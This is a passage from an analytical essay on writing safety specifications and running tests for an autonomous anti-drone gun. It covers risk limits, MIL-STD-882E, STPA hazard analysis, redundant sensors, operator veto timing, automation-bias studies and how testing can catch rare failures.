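The gun is therefore allowed to engage about one harmless object in 10,000, or roughly one a year. The specification covers how engineers meet this figure, and it is hard to show by testing that they have met it.

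If the army buys 100 guns and each is limited to one person-harming error in 100 years, it should expect up to 100 × 0.01 = 1 such error a year across the fleet. At that rate, assuming the errors are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a given year. To keep the whole fleet to one error in 100 years, each gun could engage only about one in a million harmless objects. The buyer therefore has to say whether the limit applies to each gun or to the whole fleet.

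The result also depends on where the gun stands. Near a paragliding club, one wrong engagement in ten might hurt somebody, and the permitted error rate would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The number of people who share the risk matters too. If 5,000 people shared the risk from one gun equally, each would face a 1 in 500,000 chance of harm per year. If 50 paraglider pilots bore all of it, each would face a 1 in 5,000 chance. Both cases could meet the buyer's overall limit, but the pilots would have a much stronger complaint, so a second limit on the risk to any one person makes sense.

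Correct engagements need their own limit on accidental harm. If the gun shoots down all 100 hostile drones in a year and the wreckage unexpectedly hurts somebody in one of every 1,000 shootdowns, that adds an average of 0.1 cases a year, ten times the limit the buyer set for wrong engagements.

### How the US military ranks risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, ranks risks without setting a single limit on them. It covers "mishaps", meaning unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the possible mishap. A "catastrophic" mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and "marginal"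 covers injuries that cost at least a day's work. Anything less is "negligible". The top category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills 290.

The rates in the table come from an optional appendix, and a project may use others if it documents them.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
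| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation, so a weapon with a "High" rating can still be approved, and the rating mainly determines who must sign. Under the policy that accompanied the 2012 edition, according to slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, the program manager could accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks went to the level of the program executive officer, and High risks went to the component acquisition executive, a more senior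 procurement official.

The choice of exposure unit can change who must sign to accept a risk. Suppose every person-harming error by the depot gun is fatal. At the buyer's limit, the chance of such an error is 1 in 100 per year of operation, which is a High risk. The chance is just over 1 in a million per harmless object, which is Serious, and about 1 in 50 million per minute of continuous operation, which is Medium and which the program manager could accept. The gun is equally dangerous in all three cases. The appendix allows several units, including years of service and number of firings, so a reviewer should check which unit was used before relying on the risk level.

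Local practice can also change the labels. One U.S. Air Force test centre labels the standard's "Serious" risks as "Medium" in its risk matrix.

The Department of Defense considers probability an unreliable guide for software, because engineers cannot estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they can for hardware. Instead, they rate how much control the software has on a five-level scale. The highest level is "autonomous" software, which controls dangerous hardware with no assured chance for a person or safety device to intervene. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time to intervene. The depot gun could fall into either category, depending on whether a few seconds is enough for its operator to intervene. Because an error could kill, both categories require the most demanding checks. Engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth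 safety tests. If they skip any of this work, they must record the software's contribution as a High risk. Doing all of it would improve confidence in the gun but would not show that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000.

The standard has been revised since 2012, but its basic method is the same. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, which added civilian harm to the standard, and lists no change to the risk tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed that version as the most current in June 2026. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition, MIL-STD-882F. A Senate bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the Department of Defense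 to categorise autonomous weapons by the human judgement needed to limit risks to its personnel and to civilians.

Before an official accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree, but nobody has to agree on behalf of the villagers or the paragliders. Since Change 1, engineers have had to identify any applicable civilian-harm requirements and put them in the specification. But the new definition of civilian harm, as Hales quotes it, covers only harm from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", so if the gun killed a paraglider in peacetime, his death would count as a mishap but not as civilian harm.

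## Writing the specification

The buyer of the depot gun has decided that wrong engagements may hurt somebody at most once in 100 years, which allows the gun to engage about one harmless object in 10,000. To build the gun, engineers also need to know which way it may point, how often it may fire and what it should do if the cable to the operator's cabin breaks. If the specification leaves such a question open, a programmer will settle it while writing the code, perhaps without realizing that someone's life depends on it.

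### From losses to requirements

Engineers can look for these questions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. STPA starts from the outcomes people want to avoid, because a system can kill somebody while every part works, as the gun did when it shot the paraglider. Many older methods start from a part that might break. The depot gun's engineers could follow the steps in the *STPA Handbook* like this.

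They first list the losses. A loss is anything unacceptable to anyone with a stake in the system, and a failed mission counts.

- L-1: The gun kills or injures a bystander or one of the army's own soldiers.
- L-2: A drone attack kills or injures guards, or destroys the ammunition.
- L-3: The gun damages civilian property or a friendly aircraft.

Next they look for hazards, which in STPA must be states that the designers have some control over. A paraglider near the depot is not a hazard, because the engineers cannot keep him away. The Handbook gives the example of a nuclear plant, whose designers cannot control the wind but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. A loose bolt is a cause rather than a hazard, and analysts who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

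- H-1: The gun fires at something that is not a legitimate target (L-1, L-3).
- H-2: The gun fires where shells or wreckage can land on people or property (L-1, L-3).
- H-3: The gun does not fire at a hostile drone within its reach (L-2).

The engineers turn each hazard into a requirement by inverting it, so H-1 becomes "the gun must not fire at anything that is not a legitimate target". They add a second requirement that if the gun does fire at such an object, the system must detect the error and stop within a stated time. They do not yet decide how the system will meet these requirements, because choosing a solution early can hide a better one.

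They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The commander gives orders to the operator, the operator enables or holds the software, and the software directs the gun. Information travels back up the same chain. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the situation that can be wrong. The operator who pressed "hold" was wrong about what the gun was about to do.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the engineers work through all four for every command in the diagram. Two commands give these results:

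| Command | Unsafe if missing | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if early, late or out of order | Unsafe if it ends too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire", from software to gun | A hostile drone is diving at the depot | The object is a paraglider | The drone is already above the guard post | The burst goes on after the drone breaks up |
| "Hold", from operator to software | The gun has picked out a friendly drone | A hostile drone is attacking | The gun has already locked on | The hold lapses while soldiers collect the drone |

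According to the Handbook, these four categories are provably complete, but the table can still omit a case, such as the paraglider, if nobody thinks of it.

Finally, the engineers ask why each unsafe command might occur. The controller may break down, its rules may be flawed, another controller may have given it the wrong instructions, or its picture of the situation may be wrong. A correct command may also be carried out incorrectly. The same procedure covers the flawed rule that killed the paraglider, the loose part that made the gun fire low and the operator's mistaken trust in "hold".

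The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA on its ballistic missile defences, which combined several separately developed systems. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) illustrates the work with a fictional interceptor and a command called "fire enable", which lets a launch station accept orders to launch. If the command is missing, the station cannot launch a missile by accident. If the command is sent by mistake or too early, one more error could then launch a missile. If it arrives out of order with "fire disable", the station may unintentionally remain able to launch.

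In 2003 the Patriot batteries entered such a period when an officer had the launchers brought to "ready" while the software was still in automatic mode. The depot gun's specification could prevent this by requiring that no order meant only to prepare the gun can also free it to fire. Pereira and colleagues were studying accidental launches, so they set the missing command aside as a concern for the mission. It belongs in the depot gun's analysis because guards can die if the gun does not fire.

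The missile defence assessment acknowledges that it came late in development, when engineers have less freedom to change a design. *Systems-theoretic process analysis and safety-guided design of military systems* (Horney, 2017) instead applies STPA to a future military aircraft from the concept stage. An earlier MIT thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), uses Leveson's related accident model to work backwards from the Tornado shootdown to preventive measures.

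STPA is deliberately designed to analyse the worst case without estimating its likelihood. It can show that the gun needs protection against firing at paragliders, but not how often the gun will still fire at them. To address frequency, the engineers need the buyer's limit and some arithmetic.

### The threshold and the second check

Suppose the engineers can choose between two firing thresholds. At setting A, the gun catches 95 per cent of hostile drones and fires on 1 per cent of harmless objects. At setting B, it catches 80 per cent of hostile drones and fires on 0.1 per cent of harmless objects. As before, one wrong engagement in 100 hurts somebody.

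| In a year | Setting A | Setting B | Setting B with a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones stopped, of 100 | 95 | 80 | 80 at most |
| Wrong engagements, of 9,900 harmless objects | 99 | 9.9 | 9.9 at most |
| Person-harming errors | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| Average interval between them | About 1 year | About 10 years | About 101 years |

At setting A, the software classifies 99 per cent of harmless objects correctly, yet more than half of the gun's engagements are wrong. Setting B is far better, but its rate of person-harming errors is still ten times the buyer's limit of 0.01 a year. The engineers could raise the threshold again, but more than 20 hostile drones a year would then get through.

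They could instead add a second check, such as a heat camera that blocks the shot if it detects a person in the air. If the camera prevents nine in ten of the errors that would harm a person, the rate falls to 0.0099 a year and the gun just meets the limit.

This works only if the two checks fail independently. The heat camera matters only for paraglider pilots whom the radar and the ordinary camera have already misidentified. These pilots are not typical, and may be unusually far away or flying in haze that also weakens the heat image. Testers may find that the heat camera detects nine in ten pilots overall, but if it detects only half of this group, the gun will hurt somebody about once in 20 years, five times the permitted rate. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together than two similar cameras, but they may still share a power supply, a clock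 or a tracking program.

The second check costs money, takes time, and will sometimes block a correct shot. If it does so for one hostile drone in 20, setting B stops 76 drones instead of 80. Setting A would need two such checks to meet the limit, since 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099. Even with the correct shots they blocked, it would stop about 86 drones. So extra sensors may defend the depot better than a cautious threshold with fewer sensors. The engineers would then have to show that three checks fail independently, which is harder than showing it for two.

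### Limits on targets, area, time and shots

A specification can also keep the gun out of situations in which a mistake would hurt somebody, most simply by restricting what it may shoot at. John Canning proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only enemy weapons and never the people who carry them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing in 2009 about the design of unmanned military systems, doubts that this distinction will work in practice. A man may carry a rifle because local custom expects it, and a mortar may stand in a hospital car park, where an attack would kill patients. A rule against firing at anything with a person aboard is easier to apply to aircraft, because many hostile drones carry nobody. The army would need another way to deal with crewed enemy helicopters.

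The rule that led to the paraglider's death treated the absence of a friendly radio signal as a reason to fire. A safer rule would require positive evidence of a threat, such as a control signal typical of attack drones. Fewer harmless objects would meet this requirement, but the system would also miss more hostile drones once the enemy learned to fly them without that signal.

Limits on area may lower the share of wrong engagements that hurt people without changing the total number of wrong engagements. If a mechanical stop keeps the barrel from pointing over the village and this cuts that share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, half as many errors would hurt people, provided the total stayed the same. If the village lay under an eighth of the gun's sky and attacks came evenly from every direction, 10 of the 80 drones that the gun would otherwise stop would get through. An enemy who discovered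 the gap could send all 100 drones through it.

Sparrow also considers the roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea of letting armed sentry robots patrol only inside a fence with warning signs. Sparrow thinks fences may not reliably keep non-combatants out in wartime, and that weapons confined to empty places would lose much of their military value. At the depot, a fence would also fail to keep aircraft out of the airspace above.

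Limiting the gun's operating hours can reduce the number of harmless objects it encounters. Paragliders and hobby pilots mostly fly by day, so a gun that operates only at night would rarely encounter them, but the guards would need another defence in daylight.

A cap on the number of engagements does little to prevent ordinary errors, which at setting B occur about ten times a year. It is useful because it limits the harm from a fault that makes the gun misidentify everything it detects, a danger that the yearly averages above don't show. If the gun must stop after three engagements until the operator renews its permission, such a fault can cause at most three wrong engagements before a human looks. But if ten drones attack together and the operator is slow to renew permission, seven may get through.

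### Lost links, conflicting data and learning

If the gun loses contact with the operator, it can keep firing or stop. If it keeps firing, it does so without the person who might have noticed the paraglider, but if it stops, the enemy can easily disable it by jamming the link. The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion piece, describes how the use of drones and countermeasures in Ukraine has made remotely controlled drones increasingly autonomous. A designer who makes a weapon stop whenever it loses its link is working against this pressure for more autonomy.

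A fixed gun can avoid much of the problem of lost links by using a buried cable, which is hard to jam. The specification could also limit the gun to a narrower task if the cable fails, such as firing only at objects diving towards the depot faster than any paraglider can fly. Mobile weapons have fewer options. Simonsen and Berby, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, report degraded communication, confusion over roles, and mismatches between the goals of operators and autonomous drones in missions with several drones. A rule for lost links therefore also has to cover poor connections, which may deliver an order after the operator has changed it.

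Sensors can also give conflicting readings. If the radar return fits a drone and the camera image fits a gull, the cautious rule is to hold fire until the readings agree. It helps to distinguish such a conflict from a gap in the data, such as the missing friendly replies that misled the Patriot and Gettysburg crews. The depot gun's software should treat a missing reply as missing information and alert the operator when the equipment that requests replies is not working. This will also let some hostile drones through, because they never reply either.

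The specification should also require that the gun cannot change its own recognition software during use. Otherwise the software in use may differ from the software that was tested. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, write that showing self-adaptive systems to be safe remains a challenge, particularly when the changes affect safety-critical functions. An enemy could also exploit the learning, for example by flying harmless drones past the gun for weeks until it learned to ignore them.

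Diemert and Weber nevertheless consider adaptation important for handling what designers could not know in advance. A gun that cannot learn will keep missing a new kind of drone. The manufacturer can instead collect recordings, retrain and retest the software, and then send it out. This is safer but slower than letting the gun learn in use, and a correction can arrive too late, as it did at Dhahran.

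### Stopping an active weapon: the landmine rules

The depot gun's "hold" button needs a precise requirement, for example that it must stop every engagement within half a second, including those against objects the gun has already locked on to. Whether an operator can press it in time depends on the display and how much time they have. The stopping mechanism can also fail. Pereira and colleagues describe a hypothetical fault in which the launch station cuts power to the interceptor's computer before the computer has finished making the missile safe. A specification should therefore state what condition the weapon ends up in if the stop is interrupted.

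Some weapons have no operator to press a button. International law already sets numerical limits for one of them, the landmine, in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It has been in force since 1998 and had 106 parties as of July 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record. Its technical annex covers anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or fire from a distance. Manufacturers must design and build them to meet two limits:

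- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- A back-up must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than 10 may still work after four months. The back-up, self-deactivation, can therefore fail in only one of every 100 mines that depend on it. The calculation is the same as for the gun's second check, but independence is easier to achieve here because self-deactivation relies on a vital component, such as a battery, running out for good. If the self-destruct mechanism depends on the same battery and fails with it, the mine still stops working, although its explosive stays in the ground.

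The annex applies the same limits to hand-laid anti-personnel mines unless they lie in a marked area monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or other barrier. The rule is weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no percentage for them. States could postpone the limits for existing anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

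These rules show that governments can agree on a failure rate for a weapon that strikes without a human choosing the victim. But they limit only how long a mine stays dangerous, so they don't protect a child who steps on one in the first week. The annex also sets no method for proving that a type of mine meets the percentages, a problem armies have also had with cluster munitions.

The depot gun could use the timer without the explosive. Its permission to fire could expire every 12 hours unless the commander renews it, so that a forgotten gun is disabled automatically. But the gun would also be disabled during an attack if the commander forgot to renew the permission that night.

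### Sparrow on the ethics of safe design

Sparrow argues that engineers cannot treat all this as purely technical work, even after the buyer has set a limit. He starts from the requirement that an unmanned system be at least as safe as a crewed one that does a similar job equally well. He accepts that engineers can make many early improvements without taking sides on ethical questions. A better radar, for example, may catch more drones and spare more paragliders. Later, however, designers find that they can reduce a danger to one group only by increasing a danger to another, and the values at stake may have no common measure.

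Several of his examples concern robots meant to keep soldiers safe. Soldiers will walk across a field that a robot has cleared, so they may die if it missed a mine. A commander may send soldiers under fire to recover a valuable robot that has broken down. A sophisticated robot is less likely than a cheap one to break down or fail in its task, but its price gives the commander more reason to risk lives for it. Commanders may also give it harder missions, which could cancel some of its advantage. No choice of robot removes all these risks, so designers have to decide which ones to accept.

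Choosing between the two thresholds presents the same difficulty. Each year, setting B makes about 0.89 fewer person-harming errors than setting A but lets through 15 more hostile drones. If more than about 6 per cent of those drones each injured a guard, setting B would hurt more people than it spared. Someone who counts every casualty equally would then prefer setting A, while someone who thinks soldiers accept a risk that paragliders do not might still prefer B, and better data on drones would not settle their disagreement.

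The buyer has a better claim than the engineers to make these choices, but it can only make the ones it knows about. The limit of one error in 100 years covers bystanders but doesn't specify how many guards the gun may fail to protect. A buyer might also not notice that a line about radio signals would make anyone flying without a transmitter a target. The engineers who write that line are best placed to see the choice, and they should record it in the specification along with their reasons.

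### Do cautious defaults lose battles?

Many soldiers would object that nearly every choice above makes the gun slower or less likely to fire. If it fires too late or not at all, people on its own side may be killed. An enemy who knows its rules can also exploit them by attacking from over the village, flying at the speed of a paraglider or jamming the link.

Sparrow thinks people who operate unmanned systems from a distance should err on the side of caution about killing, because they are not in danger themselves. Their safety also gives designers room for checks that a soldier under fire could not use. He adds that other friendly troops may be in danger, so many missions will still call for speed. The same applies at the depot, where the operator and the guards sit beside the ammunition.

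Nuclear forces offer some evidence that a military system can be cautious and still serve its purpose. Leveson (2019) notes in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the few false alarms in nuclear command systems over 50 years led to no loss, and she largely credits conservative practice. The comparison with the depot gun is limited because false alarms about nuclear attack are rare, and an accidental launch would be so terrible that almost any delay is worth accepting. The depot gun meets a hostile drone about twice a week, and each delay risks a few lives at most.

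Aggressive settings can also be exploited. An enemy can use cheap decoys to make the gun waste ammunition, or trick it into shooting down a light aircraft and publish the film. Opponents can exploit any fixed rule, so this risk alone is not a reason to reject cautious settings. An army can make exploitation harder by keeping some rules secret and varying others, such as the hours when the gun operates.

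The objection is strongest when an attack is fast, many friendly lives are at stake and few harmless objects are nearby. A ship facing a missile in empty sea has little reason to hold fire just because its link to headquarters has failed. The objection is weaker for a gun beside a village, with 99 harmless objects for every hostile drone. One specification could cover both cases with a cautious default setting and a more aggressive one that a named commander may choose during an attack.

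The exception may become routine, as automatic mode did for Patriot units. The depot gun's aggressive setting should therefore expire after a few hours, and the gun should return to its normal threshold unless the commander renews the setting and gives a reason.

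## Designing the operator's part

The depot gun's "hold" button now has to stop any engagement within half a second. If the gun is about to fire at a paraglider, the button helps only if the operator realises this in time. The manufacturer largely decides whether that is possible when it chooses what the screen displays and how long the gun waits before firing.

### Approval, veto or mission only

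Designers usually choose between three arrangements. Under approval, the software recommends a target and the gun fires only if the operator agrees. Such a gun is not strictly an autonomous weapon system, but an operator who agrees every time adds little control. Under a veto, the gun fires by itself unless the operator stops it. Under mission-only control, a commander chooses the place, the hours and the kinds of target, and nobody reviews individual shots. Military writers often describe the human in these arrangements as "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, respectively.

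Whichever arrangement they choose, designers have to give the operator enough time, useful information, a workable alternative to agreeing and a record of the decision.

| | Approval | Veto | Mission only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check each target | Enough to notice the alert, judge it and stop the gun | Enough before activation to study the site |
| Information | The camera picture, the reasons for the match, any sensor that is not working | The same, plus what the gun will do next and when | Expected air traffic, test conditions, known errors |
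| Alternative to agreeing | Reject the target, or ask for another look | Stop one shot without switching off the gun | Narrow the limits, use another defence, refuse to activate |
| Record | What the screen displayed, the answer and the time taken | The same for every shot, including those nobody stopped | The settings, the forecast of air traffic and who approved them |

Designers can easily neglect what happens when an operator rejects a target. If doing so disables the gun for the rest of an attack, an operator in doubt will probably let it fire, since the guards' lives may depend on having the gun.

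### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

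They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

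Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, analysed responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of following its advice was 18.2 per cent for the survey group (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

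The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The adviser's testing status hardly affected the public. Military training may explain these results, but the study cannot show that it does, because the cadets were volunteers and answered three years after the public, when AI tools were far more common.

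People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing.

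The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They could also take as long as they liked, but this helped little because the symbol had gone. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedures, and a talking robot differs from a gun's display in many ways. Still, the contrast with the cadets suggests that operators need something to check the machine against. The depot gun's screen should therefore show the camera picture as well as the software's verdict.

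Better software may make the operator less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the gun select the right targets for months has little reason to expect it to target a paraglider by mistake.

All these experiments measured how often people acted on bad advice. An operator with a veto can make a fatal mistake by doing nothing, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such omissions.

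### Ignoring good advice

People can also reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn see signs of it among people with the least background in AI, who changed their answers less often than people with slightly more. Kahn and colleagues also classify the Vincennes crew's mistake as algorithm aversion, although the display may have contributed to it.

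The West Point study probably overstates how common this error is, with rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds (236 × 5), and about 44 per cent of all rounds had AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds would have had it. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer was already right. A cadet who agreed with correct advice had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

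Even a modest rate of this error matters at the depot. At setting B, the stricter of the two thresholds, the gun fires at 80 hostile drones and 9.9 harmless objects a year. Suppose an operator blocks half the wrong shots but also one in ten of the correct ones. The operator then prevents about five wrong shots a year. Only one in 100 of these would have hurt somebody, so this spares one person about every 20 years. The operator also lets eight more hostile drones through every year. It may be better to ask the operator only about doubtful cases, such as slow objects or those for which the radar and camera disagree.

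### Why a few seconds may prevent little

Suppose a light aircraft flies towards the depot at 50 metres a second. The radar detects it at 1,000 metres, and the gun must fire before the aircraft comes within 400 metres. The times below are assumptions, except the seven seconds for judging the target, which is the shorter time limit in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

- The aircraft covers the 600 metres in 600 ÷ 50 = 12 seconds.
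- The software takes 6 seconds to track and classify it, which leaves 6 seconds for a veto.
- The operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to judge the target and 0.5 to press the button. The gun needs another 0.5 to stop.
- The veto therefore takes 10 seconds and comes 4 seconds too late.

Some operators will be faster. If one in five vetoes could arrive in time, and operators recognised the mistake in six of every ten such cases, the veto would prevent 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of wrong engagements. At setting B, that would reduce the yearly number from 9.9 to about 8.7. Six in ten is a guess, but it lies between the practice scores of Horowitz and Kahn's participants (53 per cent) and the cadets (77 per cent). Even with unlimited time, operators who recognised six in ten mistakes would leave about four wrong engagements a year, or one person hurt every 25 years, while the buyer's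 limit is one every 100 years.

Designers can give the operator more time to decide. A radar that detected the aircraft at 1,200 metres would add the missing 4 seconds. A paraglider flying at 10 metres a second takes a minute to cover the same 600 metres, so a gun that always waits 6 seconds wastes most of the time available to save him. The gun could wait longer for slow objects and shorten the wait if one speeds up. Extra time doesn't help much if ten objects arrive together, because an operator who needs 10 seconds for each can check only the first few.

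An operator who must approve each shot has no such countdown, since the gun cannot fire without an answer, but a heavy workload can have a similar effect. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If both handled the same number of targets, each target received about a hundredth as much human working time. The software may have saved mostly clerical work, but it could also have reduced the time people had to question each target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

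### Human-machine teams and the case for a human check

In 2016 UNIDIR argued that human-machine teams cannot by themselves prevent unintended harm. It said that automation changes a person's work, though engineers often assume it simply takes over part of it. The person must now predict what the machine will do and deal with whatever its designers did not expect, which becomes harder as the machine becomes more complex. Aircraft autopilots have contributed to accidents while working correctly, because pilots were distracted or misunderstood what the system was doing.

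UNIDIR adds that a back-up can encourage people to take more risks. The depot gun's engineers might accept a lower threshold because an operator is watching, and the operator might relax because the software is good. A commander may also weaken the human check on purpose, for example by cutting radio contact with a weapon to surprise the enemy.

The argument shows that a human check is not enough, but not that removing it would make the gun safer. UNIDIR itself notes that the world has come very close to nuclear war more than once, and that only individuals' intuition and initiative averted it. Those cases are selective, since people remember the interventions that worked. A nuclear warning also usually leaves minutes to think. But the cases show that a person may doubt a machine's conclusion for reasons its designers never considered.

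An operator may know that the village is holding a paragliding competition, which no sensor at the depot can detect. People and software also tend to make different mistakes, so the operator may catch some that the software misses. And an operator who is too late to stop the first wrong shot can still prevent the second. These advantages are the best reasons to keep the operator, even if most vetoes fail. The engineers should set the threshold and choose the sensors as if there were no operator, so that having one adds protection.

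### Taking the blame without having control

A human check that does little to prevent harm can still determine who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

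Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring faults in the filters and investigators also criticised the control room. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them alone hid the choices of the people who had designed and run the plant.

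The depot gun's record could create the same problem. If it stores only "no veto", the operator appears to have consented to the paraglider's death. If it also stores the screen image, the 6-second window and the two other active alerts, an investigator can ask whether a competent operator could have stopped the shot. A record this detailed would also expose an operator who had a clear picture and plenty of time but was not watching.

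### The American doctrine of April 2026

The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not released to the public, includes a chapter on the future. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The operator's role would then change from approving actions to something like vetoing them. The doctrine also states that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

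A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the chapter's can both be true, because the official described current practice and the chapter concerns the future. But if the military adopts human monitoring, the official's assurance will no longer match the doctrine's use of "in the loop".

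The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Yet the doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which could leave the people who monitor the weapon with less time to intervene. To show that these people still have control, the Pentagon would need to state how many seconds they have to intervene with each type of weapon, and how often they stop a wrong shot in trials.

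## Testing for rare failures

The buyer's limit allows the depot gun to engage about one harmless object a year. A gun that engaged three a year would exceed the limit, yet it would have a 78 per cent chance of completing a month of trials without a mistake. Testers therefore need to know how much an error-free trial proves and whether trial conditions resemble those at the depot.

### From single parts to ordinary crews

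Testers usually start with single parts and finish with soldiers using the whole weapon. In the United States, developmental tests help engineers find faults while they can still change the design. In later operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in realistic conditions.

| Test | What testers do with the depot gun | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Run the radar, camera, clock and software separately, sometimes for days | Broken parts, wrong readings, a drifting clock | Faults that arise only when the parts work together |
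| Simulation | Feed the software millions of computer-generated flights | Flawed rules, rare combinations such as ten drones and a paraglider arriving together | Anything the simulator's authors did not think of |
| Range trials | Fly real drones, gliders and heated dummies past the gun | Poor aim, slow reactions, sensor trouble in real weather | Objects and places unlike those on the range |
| Operational tests | Give the gun to a normal unit for weeks and stage surprise attacks | Misread screens, wrong settings, poor maintenance | Errors too rare to occur in a few weeks |

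Running Patriot's software for four days without a restart could have revealed the clock error that contributed to the failure at Dhahran. Operational tests are more likely to reveal a misleading control, such as the original "hold" button, because it could confuse an ordinary operator on the first day even if it never confused the engineers who wrote the software.

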